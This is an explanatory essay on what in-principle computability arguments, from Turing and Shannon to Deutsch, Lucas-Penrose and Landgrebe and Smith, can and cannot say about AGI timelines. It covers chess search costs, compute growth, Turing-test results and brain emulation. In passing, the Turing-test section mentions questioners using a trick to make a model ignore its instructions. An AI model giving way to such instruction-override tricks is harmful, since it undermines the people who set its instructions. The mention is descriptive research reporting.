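# What in-principle computability arguments can and cannot tell us about AI timelines

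## Three questions: whether it is possible, what it would cost, and when

Some arguments about whether a machine could match the human mind draw on the theory of computation. An in-principle argument is about whether a computer can do something at all, given unlimited time, memory and money. The best known is that the brain is a physical object and computers can simulate physical processes, so some program on some computer could do whatever a brain does. Opponents reply that no program could, or that it would need impractical amounts of time, memory or money.

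Forecasting is a separate task. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI capability will arrive, usually given as a probability distribution over years. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do, gets the most attention, though forecasters define their targets differently.

Forecasts published in late 2026 range from 2027 into the 2040s. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that in 2027 AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers, unless people deliberately slow its development. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives a median of 2040 for full automation. The early date leaves governments and companies about a year to agree on a pause or make such systems safe, and the late date leaves them more than a decade.

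### Algorithms and universal machines

An algorithm, such as long division, is a recipe so exact that someone could follow it without understanding it. Logicians call this an "effective method", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for one. The instructions are exact and finite in number, they produce the result in a finite number of steps, a person could carry them out with pencil and paper, and they require no insight or ingenuity. These conditions require the number of steps to be finite but don't limit how large it can be. A truth table, which tests a formula of logic by trying every combination of true and false for its variables, is an effective method, but its length doubles with each extra variable. Ten variables take 1,024 rows, and a hundred take about 10^30.

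In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing gave this loose idea an exact form. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the rules determine what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. The evidence for it is strong, because logicians have defined mechanical calculation in many different ways and every serious definition has turned out to cover the same functions.

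Something is computable if a Turing machine can produce it in finite time, and some things are not computable. Church and Turing both showed in 1936 that no machine can correctly decide, for every formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is provable. So in-principle arguments can settle a question permanently, at least in mathematics.

Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitates that machine. An ordinary laptop is universal in the same sense, up to the limits of its memory. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) argued that, "considerations of speed apart", there is no need to design a new machine for each new task, because one digital computer with the right program can do them all. This let him replace the question of whether machines can think with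 the question of whether a single computer, given adequate storage, enough speed and an appropriate program, could pass for a human in a typed conversation. The theory of universality does not determine how much storage or speed the computer would need, or how to obtain the program.

### Units of compute

Researchers measure the size of a computing job in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation, and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The chess computer Deep Blue ran at 11.38 billion FLOP/s in 1997, according to IBM's company history page *Deep Blue*.

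Training compute is the total FLOP developers use to train a model, which means adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs are good. Epoch AI, a research group that collects statistics on AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Deep Blue, at its 1997 speed, would have needed about 1.4 billion years to do the same amount of computation. People measure gaps this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is sixteen orders of magnitude more than 10^10 FLOP.

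### Possibility, cost and date

When someone says that human-level AI is possible, they may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that a program with the capacity exists, just as an equation has a solution before anyone solves it. A stronger claim is that people could both find and run such a program with resources they can obtain. The strongest is that people will have found it by a particular date, such as 2035.

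Running a program can take far fewer resources than finding it. Once a company has trained a model, answering one question with it takes a minute fraction of the training compute. Finding the model took all of that compute, plus data, failed experiments and the years of research that led to a method worth scaling up. In principle the gap could be far wider, because a program that would fit on a cheap computer might never be found.

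The case for possibility usually rests on the physical Church-Turing principle, the physicist David Deutsch's claim that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Even if the principle is true, it doesn't specify how much computation the simulation would take, because computability requires only that the number of steps be finite, whether it is twelve or 10^120.

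### Perfect chess and good chess

Chess illustrates all of this, and its history is complete. Before any machine could play a respectable game, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that perfect play is possible "in principle". A program would list every legal move from the present position, then every reply, and so on to the end of every line of play. Every line ends, because the rules allow a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program would mark each final position as a win, a draw or a loss, then work backwards, assuming that each player always picks their best move. This procedure gives every position its true value, and a programmer could write it down in a page or so.

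Shannon then estimated how long an exhaustive search of chess would take. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and forty such pairs give 10^120 lines of play. He wrote that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though the division actually gives about 3 × 10^106 years. Faster hardware barely helps. At 10^18 lines per second, the search would take 10^102 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

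That figure is for only one method. Many lines of play pass through the same positions, and Shannon estimated the number of possible positions at roughly 10^43. A machine that worked out the value of each position only once would need about 10^77 times less computation. At 10^18 positions per second, it would still take around twenty million times the age of the universe, and it would need somewhere to store the results. The proof that perfect chess is computable is compatible with either amount of computation, and a more efficient method may exist.

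Shannon compared chess with Nim, a game in which players take turns removing matches from piles. The existence proof for chess also works for Nim, since Nim too is a finite game without chance or hidden information. But Nim has a shortcut. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play; otherwise that player can win. When Shannon wrote, people had already built a machine that played Nim perfectly by this rule. Someone who knew only that both games were computable could not have guessed that a few switches would be enough to play Nim perfectly, while an exhaustive search of chess would take longer than the stars will last.

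Shannon recommended giving up perfect play in chess. His program would look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a rough formula: nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, with small corrections for factors such as weak pawns and freedom of movement. It would choose the move that led to the best score if the opponent replied as well as possible.

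Deep Blue, which IBM built to beat the world champion, descended from that design. It defeated Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built the machine, report in *Deep Blue* that it averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches. In three minutes it could examine every line to a depth of about twelve half-moves, six by each player, and follow selected lines much further. Its scoring formula had over 8,000 features. Three minutes at that speed comes to about 2 × 10^10 positions, so Deep Blue beat the champion with about 110 orders of magnitude less work than Shannon's exhaustive search would need.

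A machine does not have to play perfect chess to beat Kasparov. A sceptic in 1950 who assumed that world-class chess required calculating 10^120 variations could have done the arithmetic correctly and still wrongly concluded that no machine would ever play at that level. The same caution applies to AI in general when someone estimates the computation needed for a perfect or exact version of an ability that humans have only roughly. Chess is a favourable case, though, because its rules are fixed, wins are unambiguous, and programmers could draw on decades of master play to decide what to put in the scoring formula. For much of what people do at work, nobody can write down such a formula.

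Nobody could have derived the year 1997 from Shannon's proof either. A forecaster needed to know what level of machine play would beat a champion and how fast machines were approaching it. Deep Thought, a predecessor of Deep Blue, searched about 700,000 positions per second in the late 1980s. One could have extrapolated from that speed, but not known what speed would be enough to beat Kasparov. In February 1996 the first version of Deep Blue searched 50 to 100 million positions per second and lost to him 4–2. Before the 1997 rematch the team more than doubled the number of chess chips, but Campbell and colleagues spent the vast majority of their own time on the scoring formula. The date therefore depended on chess knowledge as well as hardware, and people could extrapolate only the hardware. The level needed to beat Kasparov became apparent only about a year before Deep Blue reached it.

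### From a cost to a date

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI with some ability needs R FLOP of training compute, that the largest run so far used C, and that the largest run grows by a factor g each year. Then the wait in years is log(R/C) divided by log(g). Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Chip supply grows more slowly: according to Josh You of Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips for ever, so 2.5 is a reasonable guess at a slower future. Counting from a run the size of Grok 4's, the formula gives these waits:

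| Training compute needed | Wait at 5× a year | Wait at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | 2 years | 3 years |
| 10^30 FLOP | 5 years | 8 years |
| 10^35 FLOP | 12 years | 21 years |
| 10^40 FLOP | 19 years | 33 years |

Every entry in the table is consistent with the same proof that the AI is possible. The choice of row, R, matters more than the choice of column, and R is also the quantity people know least about. Algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, shrinks R while C grows. If better methods cut the requirement threefold each year, the 12-year wait for 10^35 FLOP becomes 7 years. The formula leaves out data and any ability that more compute would not produce.

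In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits play his imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. That capacity was about 6,000 times the storage of the Manchester computer he worked with. It equals 125 megabytes, and the hard disk of a home computer in 2000 held far more, but no program played the game that well until the large language models of the 2020s.

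In the dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, offers a way to describe what went wrong in forecasts like that one. He argues that the date of AGI depends on three factors: the computing power available over time, the growth of knowledge about algorithms and cognition, and how much computing power AGI would require at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first from graphs, but he writes that "we know almost nothing" about the third, and not knowing any one of them is enough to make the forecast date unreliable.

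Yudkowsky is nonetheless confident of what he calls "AGI eventually". He thinks people cannot predict when it will arrive: "That is almost never done, not until things are 2 years out". His evidence is a few famous cases. People foresaw heavier-than-air flight but not that it would come in 1903, and nuclear weapons but not that they would come in 1945. He does not count successful forecasts against failed ones, so "almost never" is an impression, though a plausible one. His claim also leaves room for short-range forecasts, such as those that now name 2027.

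His confidence in "eventually" depends on more than possibility. He gives three reasons for it: human brains solve the problem, so it must be solvable in principle; people keep trying to solve it; and they are making progress, if slowly. If everyone stopped trying, or if progress stalled for good, brains would still be evidence that general intelligence is possible, but there would be no reason to expect anyone to build it.

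## The argument from universal computation

Yudkowsky's first reason for expecting AGI eventually was that human brains already solve the problem. Turing had set out the argument behind that remark in May 1951, in a BBC radio talk called *Can Digital Computers Think?*. Since digital computers are universal, he reasoned, a suitably programmed one will behave like a brain if a brain is a sort of machine. In today's terms the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

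1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer with enough time and memory can simulate any finite physical system.
3. So there is a program that would make a universal computer respond to any input as that brain would.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The conclusion is only about behaviour. Forecasters don't need to settle whether the program would understand or feel anything, because a program that did a chemist's work would change chemistry either way.

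### Deutsch's physical principle

The Church-Turing thesis does not establish the second premise, because it is about people following mechanical procedures, not physical systems such as neurons. The thesis could be true even if no Turing machine could calculate the behavior of some physical process. To cover physical processes, Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, restated the thesis as a claim about physics, that a universal machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system".

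On his definition, a machine perfectly simulates a system if some program makes the two indistinguishable in every experiment on their inputs and outputs. If the system behaves randomly, the machine must produce the same results with the same probabilities. "Finite means" requires that at each step only a finite part of the machine moves, that the motion depends only on the state of a finite part, and that the rule for the motion can be written in a finite number of symbols.

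Turing's machine fails this test. In classical physics, a swinging pendulum can have any position and speed within a range, so its possible states form a continuum. There are only as many finite inputs for a Turing machine's tape as there are whole numbers, which is too few to label every state of the pendulum. The machine can approximate the pendulum as closely as anyone likes, but Deutsch wanted perfect simulation.

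Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer. Its memory consists of two-state quantum systems, and a programmer can prepare each one in a weighted combination of 0 and 1, written cos θ|0⟩ + sin θ|1⟩. The angle θ can take any value, so the machine accepts a continuum of inputs. Measuring such a bit gives 0 with probability cos²θ, so the machine can generate random events with exactly the same odds as a physical system. Deutsch then proved that it can perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space, which roughly means a system with finitely many distinguishable states. The proof relies partly on the fact that no real object is completely isolated from the heat of its surroundings, so its behaviour is always slightly random. Deutsch showed that any such noisy behaviour is an exact probability mixture of behaviours that the computer can run.

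The quantum computer matters less for AI than its role in the proof suggests, because it computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as Turing's machine. An ordinary computer can calculate the probability of any outcome the quantum computer might produce, to any precision, though it may take vastly longer.

Deutsch proved in 1985 that quantum theory is compatible with the principle. He wrote that whether nature obeys it "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better. In his later popular writing, he claims more than his 1985 paper supports. In a passage from his essay "Creative Blocks", quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he writes that universality was a guess until he "proved it" in the 1980s.

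The physics known so far fits the principle. Deutsch cites a result from the theory of black holes that a surface of area A can enclose at most exp(Ac³/4ħG) distinguishable states, where c is the speed of light, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and G is the gravitational constant. For a sphere ten centimetres in radius, about the size of a head, the limit is about 10^68 bits. The argument needs only a finite limit, but this one is about 10^59 times the storage that Turing thought would be enough for the imitation game.

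### Randomness, continuity and unknown physics

Few people in this debate deny that the brain is physical, but more dispute whether a computer can simulate it. In his 1951 talk, Turing mentioned the astronomer Arthur Eddington's argument that quantum indeterminacy makes it impossible, even in theory, to predict what a brain will do. Deutsch's definition answers this objection because a simulation only has to match the probability of each outcome, not predict which one occurs. Matching the probabilities is enough to simulate a mathematician, for example, because the person would still be a mathematician if a random event in their brain had gone the other way.

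A related worry is that nerve impulses vary continuously, while a digital computer moves between discrete states. Turing answered it in 1950 using the example of the differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine. No digital computer could predict exactly what the analyser would type when asked for the value of π. But a computer could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

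The remaining possibility is that the brain depends on physics that no computer can even approximate, as the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose believes. His main evidence comes from logic rather than neuroscience. Deutsch rejects this view as implausible and adds, in the abridged "Creative Blocks" on the Oxford Martin School website (2012), that most researchers in quantum computation agree with him.

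### The Gödel argument of Lucas and Penrose

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules exact enough for a machine to check every proof. He showed that for any such system that includes ordinary arithmetic and proves no falsehoods, one can build a sentence G of arithmetic that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, G would be false, and the system would have proved a falsehood. So the system does not prove G, which means G is true.

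The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this puts human minds beyond any machine, and Penrose developed the argument in books of 1989 and 1994. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, a defence of their position, lays it out in steps close to these:

1. Suppose that some machine M proves exactly those statements of a certain type that an ideal human mathematician can prove. The type is claims that a particular computation never stops, such as a search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes.
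2. By Gödel's theorem there is a true statement G of this type that M cannot prove.
3. The mathematician can recognise that M never proves a falsehood, and can see that G must then be true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that M cannot, which contradicts the supposition.
5. M could have been any machine, so no machine matches the mathematician.

Gödel's theorem supplies only the second step. Most critics attack the third, in which the mathematician recognises that M makes no mistakes. This step requires people to tell that the one system matching their own ability is consistent. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) summarises the usual intuition, which is only that insightful people can tell that many formal systems are consistent. A system that matches their own ability might run to billions of symbols, and nobody could confirm by reading it that it never errs.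 Someone who cannot confirm this knows only that G is true *if* M makes no mistakes, and M can prove that conditional too.

Human mathematicians also make mistakes, including about consistency. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, spent years building a system of axioms that Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 to be contradictory. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, so it would not cover a machine that made mistakes at a similar rate.

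A machine can step outside a system by adopting its sentence G as a new axiom, just as a defender might say people always can. It can do this repeatedly, but Gödel's theorem applies to each larger machine. Turing recognized this in 1950. He wrote that a person may outdo one particular machine on the question built to defeat it, but that nobody outdoes all machines at once, and that there is no proof that the human intellect is free of similar limits. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) likewise concludes that human mathematical reasoning, if modeled as a finite formal system, has undecidable statements of its own.

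Penrose later tried to avoid the assumption that people can inspect M. In the version that *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes, a mathematician supposes "I am F", where F is some formal system, and adds that belief to F to get a larger system F′. She trusts her own reasoning, so she concludes that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. F′ cannot prove that sentence, so she cannot be F. This version still requires her to be certain that her reasoning never goes wrong. Without that certainty, she might be F without being able to prove it.

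*Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense the mathematician David Hilbert originally had in mind. It does so by checking derivations one at a time, without proving the single sentence covering all derivations that Gödel showed to be unprovable. If that is right, Lucas and Penrose were wrong to suppose that machines cannot recognize their own consistency in this sense. Gödel's sentence remains unprovable, though, so answering the five steps above still requires the other replies.

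Even if the argument succeeded, it would have little bearing on forecasts. It would show that people and machines differ on statements that logicians construct to defeat a given machine, which employers do not need anyone to settle. A limit on machines also does not always distinguish them from people. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) uses results from Gödel and Turing to derive limits for AI systems, but explicitly does not aim to show any gap between AI and human reasoning.

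### Landgrebe and Smith's objections

Landgrebe and Smith argued in an earlier book that AGI is mathematically impossible. Their *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends that thesis against the argument from universal computation. They describe their position as strict materialism and accept that the brain is entirely physical, but they raise three objections to the argument.

They begin by pointing out that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. That is correct, and Deutsch said so in 1985. This point would matter more if they thought the brain broke the principle, but they explicitly do not claim that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if people knew them.

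Their second objection is stronger. A simulation needs equations and a starting state, and for a brain that would mean the quantum state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and of the surroundings they exchange energy and information with. Nobody can measure that. If the brain is chaotic, meaning that small differences in its state grow exponentially, more precise measurements would extend predictions only slowly. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) gives the standard formula for how far ahead one can predict such a system: T = (1/λ) log(δ/Cε), where ε is the error in the initial measurement, δ is the largest error one will tolerate, λ is the rate at which errors grow and C is a constant. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold reduction in measurement error adds the same fixed amount of time.

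This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build AGI by copying a particular brain particle by particle, and coarser forms of brain emulation face a milder version of the problem. But it doesn't undermine the conclusion that a suitable program exists. Landgrebe and Smith accept that conclusion when they call in-principle simulability compatible with their view, but they claim that people will never find such a program.

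The third objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce one course of events and would not be a model that could predict an open environment. But the original brain copes with an open environment without such a model.

These objections rest on a theory about learning that depends on the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. In a non-ergodic process the two averages differ, so what happens to one individual depends on its own history. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether your wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player has about as many wins as losses, and a win followed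 by a loss multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a fall of about 5 per cent a round. If many people each start with $100 and play 100 rounds, their average wealth at the end is about $13,000 because of a few enormous winners, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

Machine learning fits a model to past examples. The mathematical guarantee that the model will do well on new examples assumes that they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so the future never comes from the same distribution as the training data and the guarantee never holds.

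The gamble is easy to learn, however. A program that watched a few hundred rounds would discover the two multipliers and their equal odds, and could then warn a player not to stake everything each time. Wealth is non-ergodic here, but the rule that generates it stays the same. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, where they see no such regularity. We have to find out by trying how much regularity human affairs contain, and having no guarantee of success does not prove that the attempt will fail. People have no guarantee either, yet Landgrebe and Smith hold that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, an ability they call intelligence. Since they are materialists, they must also hold that a physical system does this, and that evolution produced this system without anyone first writing down its equations.

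An AI does not need to simulate a brain. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without simulating his, and knowing the position of every particle in his head would not have helped its designers. The argument from universal computation uses the brain only to show that at least one suitable program exists. Developers can look for a different one, and they do so by training networks on data. Landgrebe and Smith reply that no data could be adequate, and that the theorems showing that a large enough network can represent almost any function do not show that training will find the right one. So the dispute is about what trained systems can do.

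### Contaminated benchmarks and new theorems

Landgrebe and Smith argue that developers have misled themselves with benchmarks, the standard tests on which they compare models. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the best models scored nearly 80 per cent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and finding serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them. OpenAI also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, a strong sign that the solutions had been in their training data. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code, leading models at first scored about 23 per cent. Landgrebe and Smith note that its tasks are also harder, so the presence of answers in training data explains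 only part of the gap.

They write that compromised tests weaken the evidence for general intelligence and do not provide evidence against its possibility. But they also predict that machines will fail on tests with fresh material, because the machines cannot cope with sequences of text that were absent from their training data.

An unsolved mathematical problem is a test of that kind, because no training set can contain a proof that nobody has found. On 18 October 2026, nine days after the date on Landgrebe and Smith's paper, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Gil Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*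 (2026) reports that in November an AI disproved a long-standing conjecture about paths along the edges of many-dimensional solids, and that the disproof also passed Lean. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that in December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology. AI systems also overturned several hypotheses about how hard computational problems are.

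Contamination cannot explain these results, because the proofs were not in the literature the models were trained on. The prediction about unfamiliar text has therefore failed, at least in mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith could still answer that mathematics is like chess, because its rules never change and a checker can confirm success, while their thesis is about conversation and work in changing surroundings. New theorems do not settle whether the thesis holds in those settings.

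### Deutsch's missing idea

People who accept the argument from universal computation still disagree widely about dates, and Deutsch declines to give one. The Oxford Martin School version of "Creative Blocks" argues that AGI must be possible because of the universality of computation. It also says that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been.

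Deutsch blames philosophy for the lack of progress towards AGI. He thinks people differ from other animals and from ordinary programs in that they create new explanations. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks they do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Until researchers understand that process well enough to specify it, he argues, neither faster computers nor more neuroscience will help. He thinks it plausible that only a single idea is missing. Humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so he reasons that the information for the ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. Nobody can predict from a graph when an idea will arrive, so his position is compatible with AGI next year or in three centuries.

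Events since 2012 have gone against part of this diagnosis. Deutsch compared the view of an AGI as a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas with the old medical theory of bodily humours. Developers of language models took roughly that route, training networks on large amounts of text and then rewarding good answers, and the resulting systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Deutsch can still deny that these systems are AGIs. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test for a future GPT-8, Deutsch responded that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. A model that proves a conjecture because someone asked it to does not meet that standard. Deutsch also thinks that nobody can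 test for AGI the way they would test a piece of software, which leaves forecasters with nothing to measure.

### Turing's forecast and the test of 2025

Turing did give a date, and he based it on an estimate of storage. In 1950 he put the brain's capacity at between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits. He inclined to the lower figures, thought that only a small fraction served the higher kinds of thinking, and said he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10^9 digits, about half the contents of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He did not think computers needed to be faster, because their parts were already about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The remaining problem was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people could produce 10^9 digits in fifty years if they discarded nothing and, as the arithmetic implies, worked every day.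 He hoped for a quicker method, and suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it.

In the 1951 talk, Turing acknowledged the argument's weak point. He said that programming a computer to behave like a brain was like trying to write a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island. The writer is short of paper, and would not know what to write even with plenty of it. By 2000 storage was abundant, but programmers still did not know how to write a program that behaved like a brain.

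Turing's forecast also depended on how hard the test was, though his belief in universality did not change. The 1950 forecast was for a five-minute test. In a second broadcast, in January 1952, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in a much harder test, with no questions barred, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

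For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a test close to the easier one. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, a questioner exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the questioner that they were human, while others were also told to adopt the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The comparison group included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table below gives the results of 1,023 games. Its last column shows the figure that Turing forecast would be no more than 70 per cent.

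| Machine | Questioners chose the machine as the human | Questioners identified the human correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

Four of the six set-ups met Turing's criterion, about 25 years after the date he predicted. Questioners picked GPT-4.5 with its persona over the real human nearly three times out of four, far more often than he forecast. His criterion was also fairly lenient, as ELIZA fooled questioners among the online workers 27 per cent of the time, just short of the 30 per cent required.

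None of this settles the 1952 forecast, because a determined examiner with a whole day and no questions barred would be much harder to fool. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that such experiments involve strangers conversing by text for a few minutes, and that in an earlier study people who knew language models well were better at detecting them. Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of that kind. Their questioners tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games, while 61 per cent included small talk. Questioners did best when they said something strange or tried a standard trick for making a model ignore its instructions.

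Turing's storage estimate of 10^9 binary digits looks low, at least for the method that eventually worked. LLaMa-3.1-405B contains about 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10^12 digits, some 6,500 times his estimate. A smaller program might also pass, so this does not prove him wrong about the minimum. Sixty programmers each writing a thousand digits a day would have needed about 300,000 years to write a program as large as LLaMa-3.1-405B by hand. Meta's engineers instead wrote the code that trains the model, and the training process set the numbers.

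## Substrate independence and brain emulation

If the argument from universal computation is sound, some program would respond as a particular brain does. The argument does not settle how much of the brain's biology that program would have to reproduce. Many people who expect human-level AI assume the program could ignore nearly all of the biology, because they accept substrate independence, the claim that a mental capacity depends on the pattern of processing and not on the material that carries it out.

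The only kind of substrate independence that forecasters need is the claim that a chip could match every human ability. People often confuse this with two other claims. Universality is about which programs a machine can run, and has no bearing on whether an ability such as judging a colleague's mood consists of running a program. Functionalism about consciousness holds that anything with the right causal organisation is conscious, whether it is made of cells or silicon. Someone can reject functionalism and still believe that a chip could match every human ability.

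### Multiple realizability

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the classic argument for substrate independence in the 1960s. Some of his contemporaries held that a mental state such as pain is identical to a particular physical state of the brain. Putnam replied that mammals, reptiles and octopuses presumably all feel pain, though their brains differ greatly, and that a creature from another planet might feel it too. If so, pain cannot be identical to any one physical state. He proposed that a state counts as pain because of its causes and effects. Injury tends to cause it, and it tends to cause avoidance and a wish for it to stop. Philosophers use the term "multiple realizability" for the idea that very different physical systems can share a mental state.

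The animals Putnam cites all think with neurons, so they are poor evidence that anything could think without them. Better evidence about abilities has accumulated since. Gears, relays and chips have all done arithmetic, Deep Blue played chess at Kasparov's level, and OpenAI's models have proved theorems that mathematicians could not. Each case shows that one ability does not need neurons. A sceptic can still say that the abilities machines lack do need neurons, and past successes cannot refute that.

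### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

A well-known thought experiment is meant to show that an artificial system could have every ability a human brain has. In the version in the philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), a tiny device attaches itself to a neuron in a living brain, learns to copy its behaviour, and then replaces it. The process repeats until the whole brain is artificial. If every device responds to its neighbours exactly as the original neuron did, the person behaves exactly as before.

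Chalmers uses the story to argue about consciousness. If the artificial brain is not conscious, then consciousness either vanished when the device replaced one particular neuron or faded while the person went on insisting that nothing had changed. He finds both implausible and concludes that consciousness remains throughout. He calls it an "organizational invariant", a property shared by any system with the same causal organisation. Being a computer is another such property, so a simulated computer is a computer. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, because wetness depends on more than causal organisation.

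The story proves little about ability because its conclusion follows directly from the assumption that each device copies its neuron perfectly. Chalmers says he assumes such copies are possible "in order to ask whether they will be conscious". The story is still useful because it replaces a vague question about minds with a narrower one about what a neuron does to its surroundings and whether a device could do the same.

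### Objections about understanding and experience

The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the most famous attack on the idea that running the right program is enough to have a mind. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and by following the rules he sends back answers that a native speaker would think came from a fluent speaker. Searle argued that the man understands none of the Chinese, and that a computer running the same rules would understand none of it either. Critics answer that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese, even though the man does not. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and would still not understand Chinese.

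Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the room's answers are perfect, so it sets no limit on what machines can do, whether or not the room understands Chinese. Chalmers sets the argument aside for that reason, defining intelligence by a system's outputs.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, a name Searle had used for his own position. Seth thinks that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and in particular on how a body constantly regulates itself to stay alive. He separates consciousness from intelligence and does not argue that machines must remain incompetent. His view would limit what machines can do only if some tasks required experience, and nobody has identified such a task. Today's models can prove theorems, so either they are conscious, contrary to Seth's view, or theorem-proving does not require experience.

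### How fine a copy has to be

A more serious objection for forecasters accepts that a brain's abilities depend on its organisation, but holds that this organisation extends down to the chemistry. A calculator's arithmetic does not depend on the details of its chips because engineers designed the circuits to treat any voltage within a certain range as a 1. Neurons evolved without any pressure to keep their computation independent of their chemical details.

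The roundworm *C. elegans* provides some evidence for this. It has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had a wiring diagram of them since 1986. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often did not follow the path expected from the wiring, because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses, the junctions where one cell passes signals to another. The worm has genes for more than 300 small signalling proteins of this kind, and no simulation of it includes them.

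A synapse tends to strengthen when the sending cell fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving cell, and to weaken when the order is reversed. So a brain emulation with slightly wrong timing might behave normally for an hour and then learn the wrong things.

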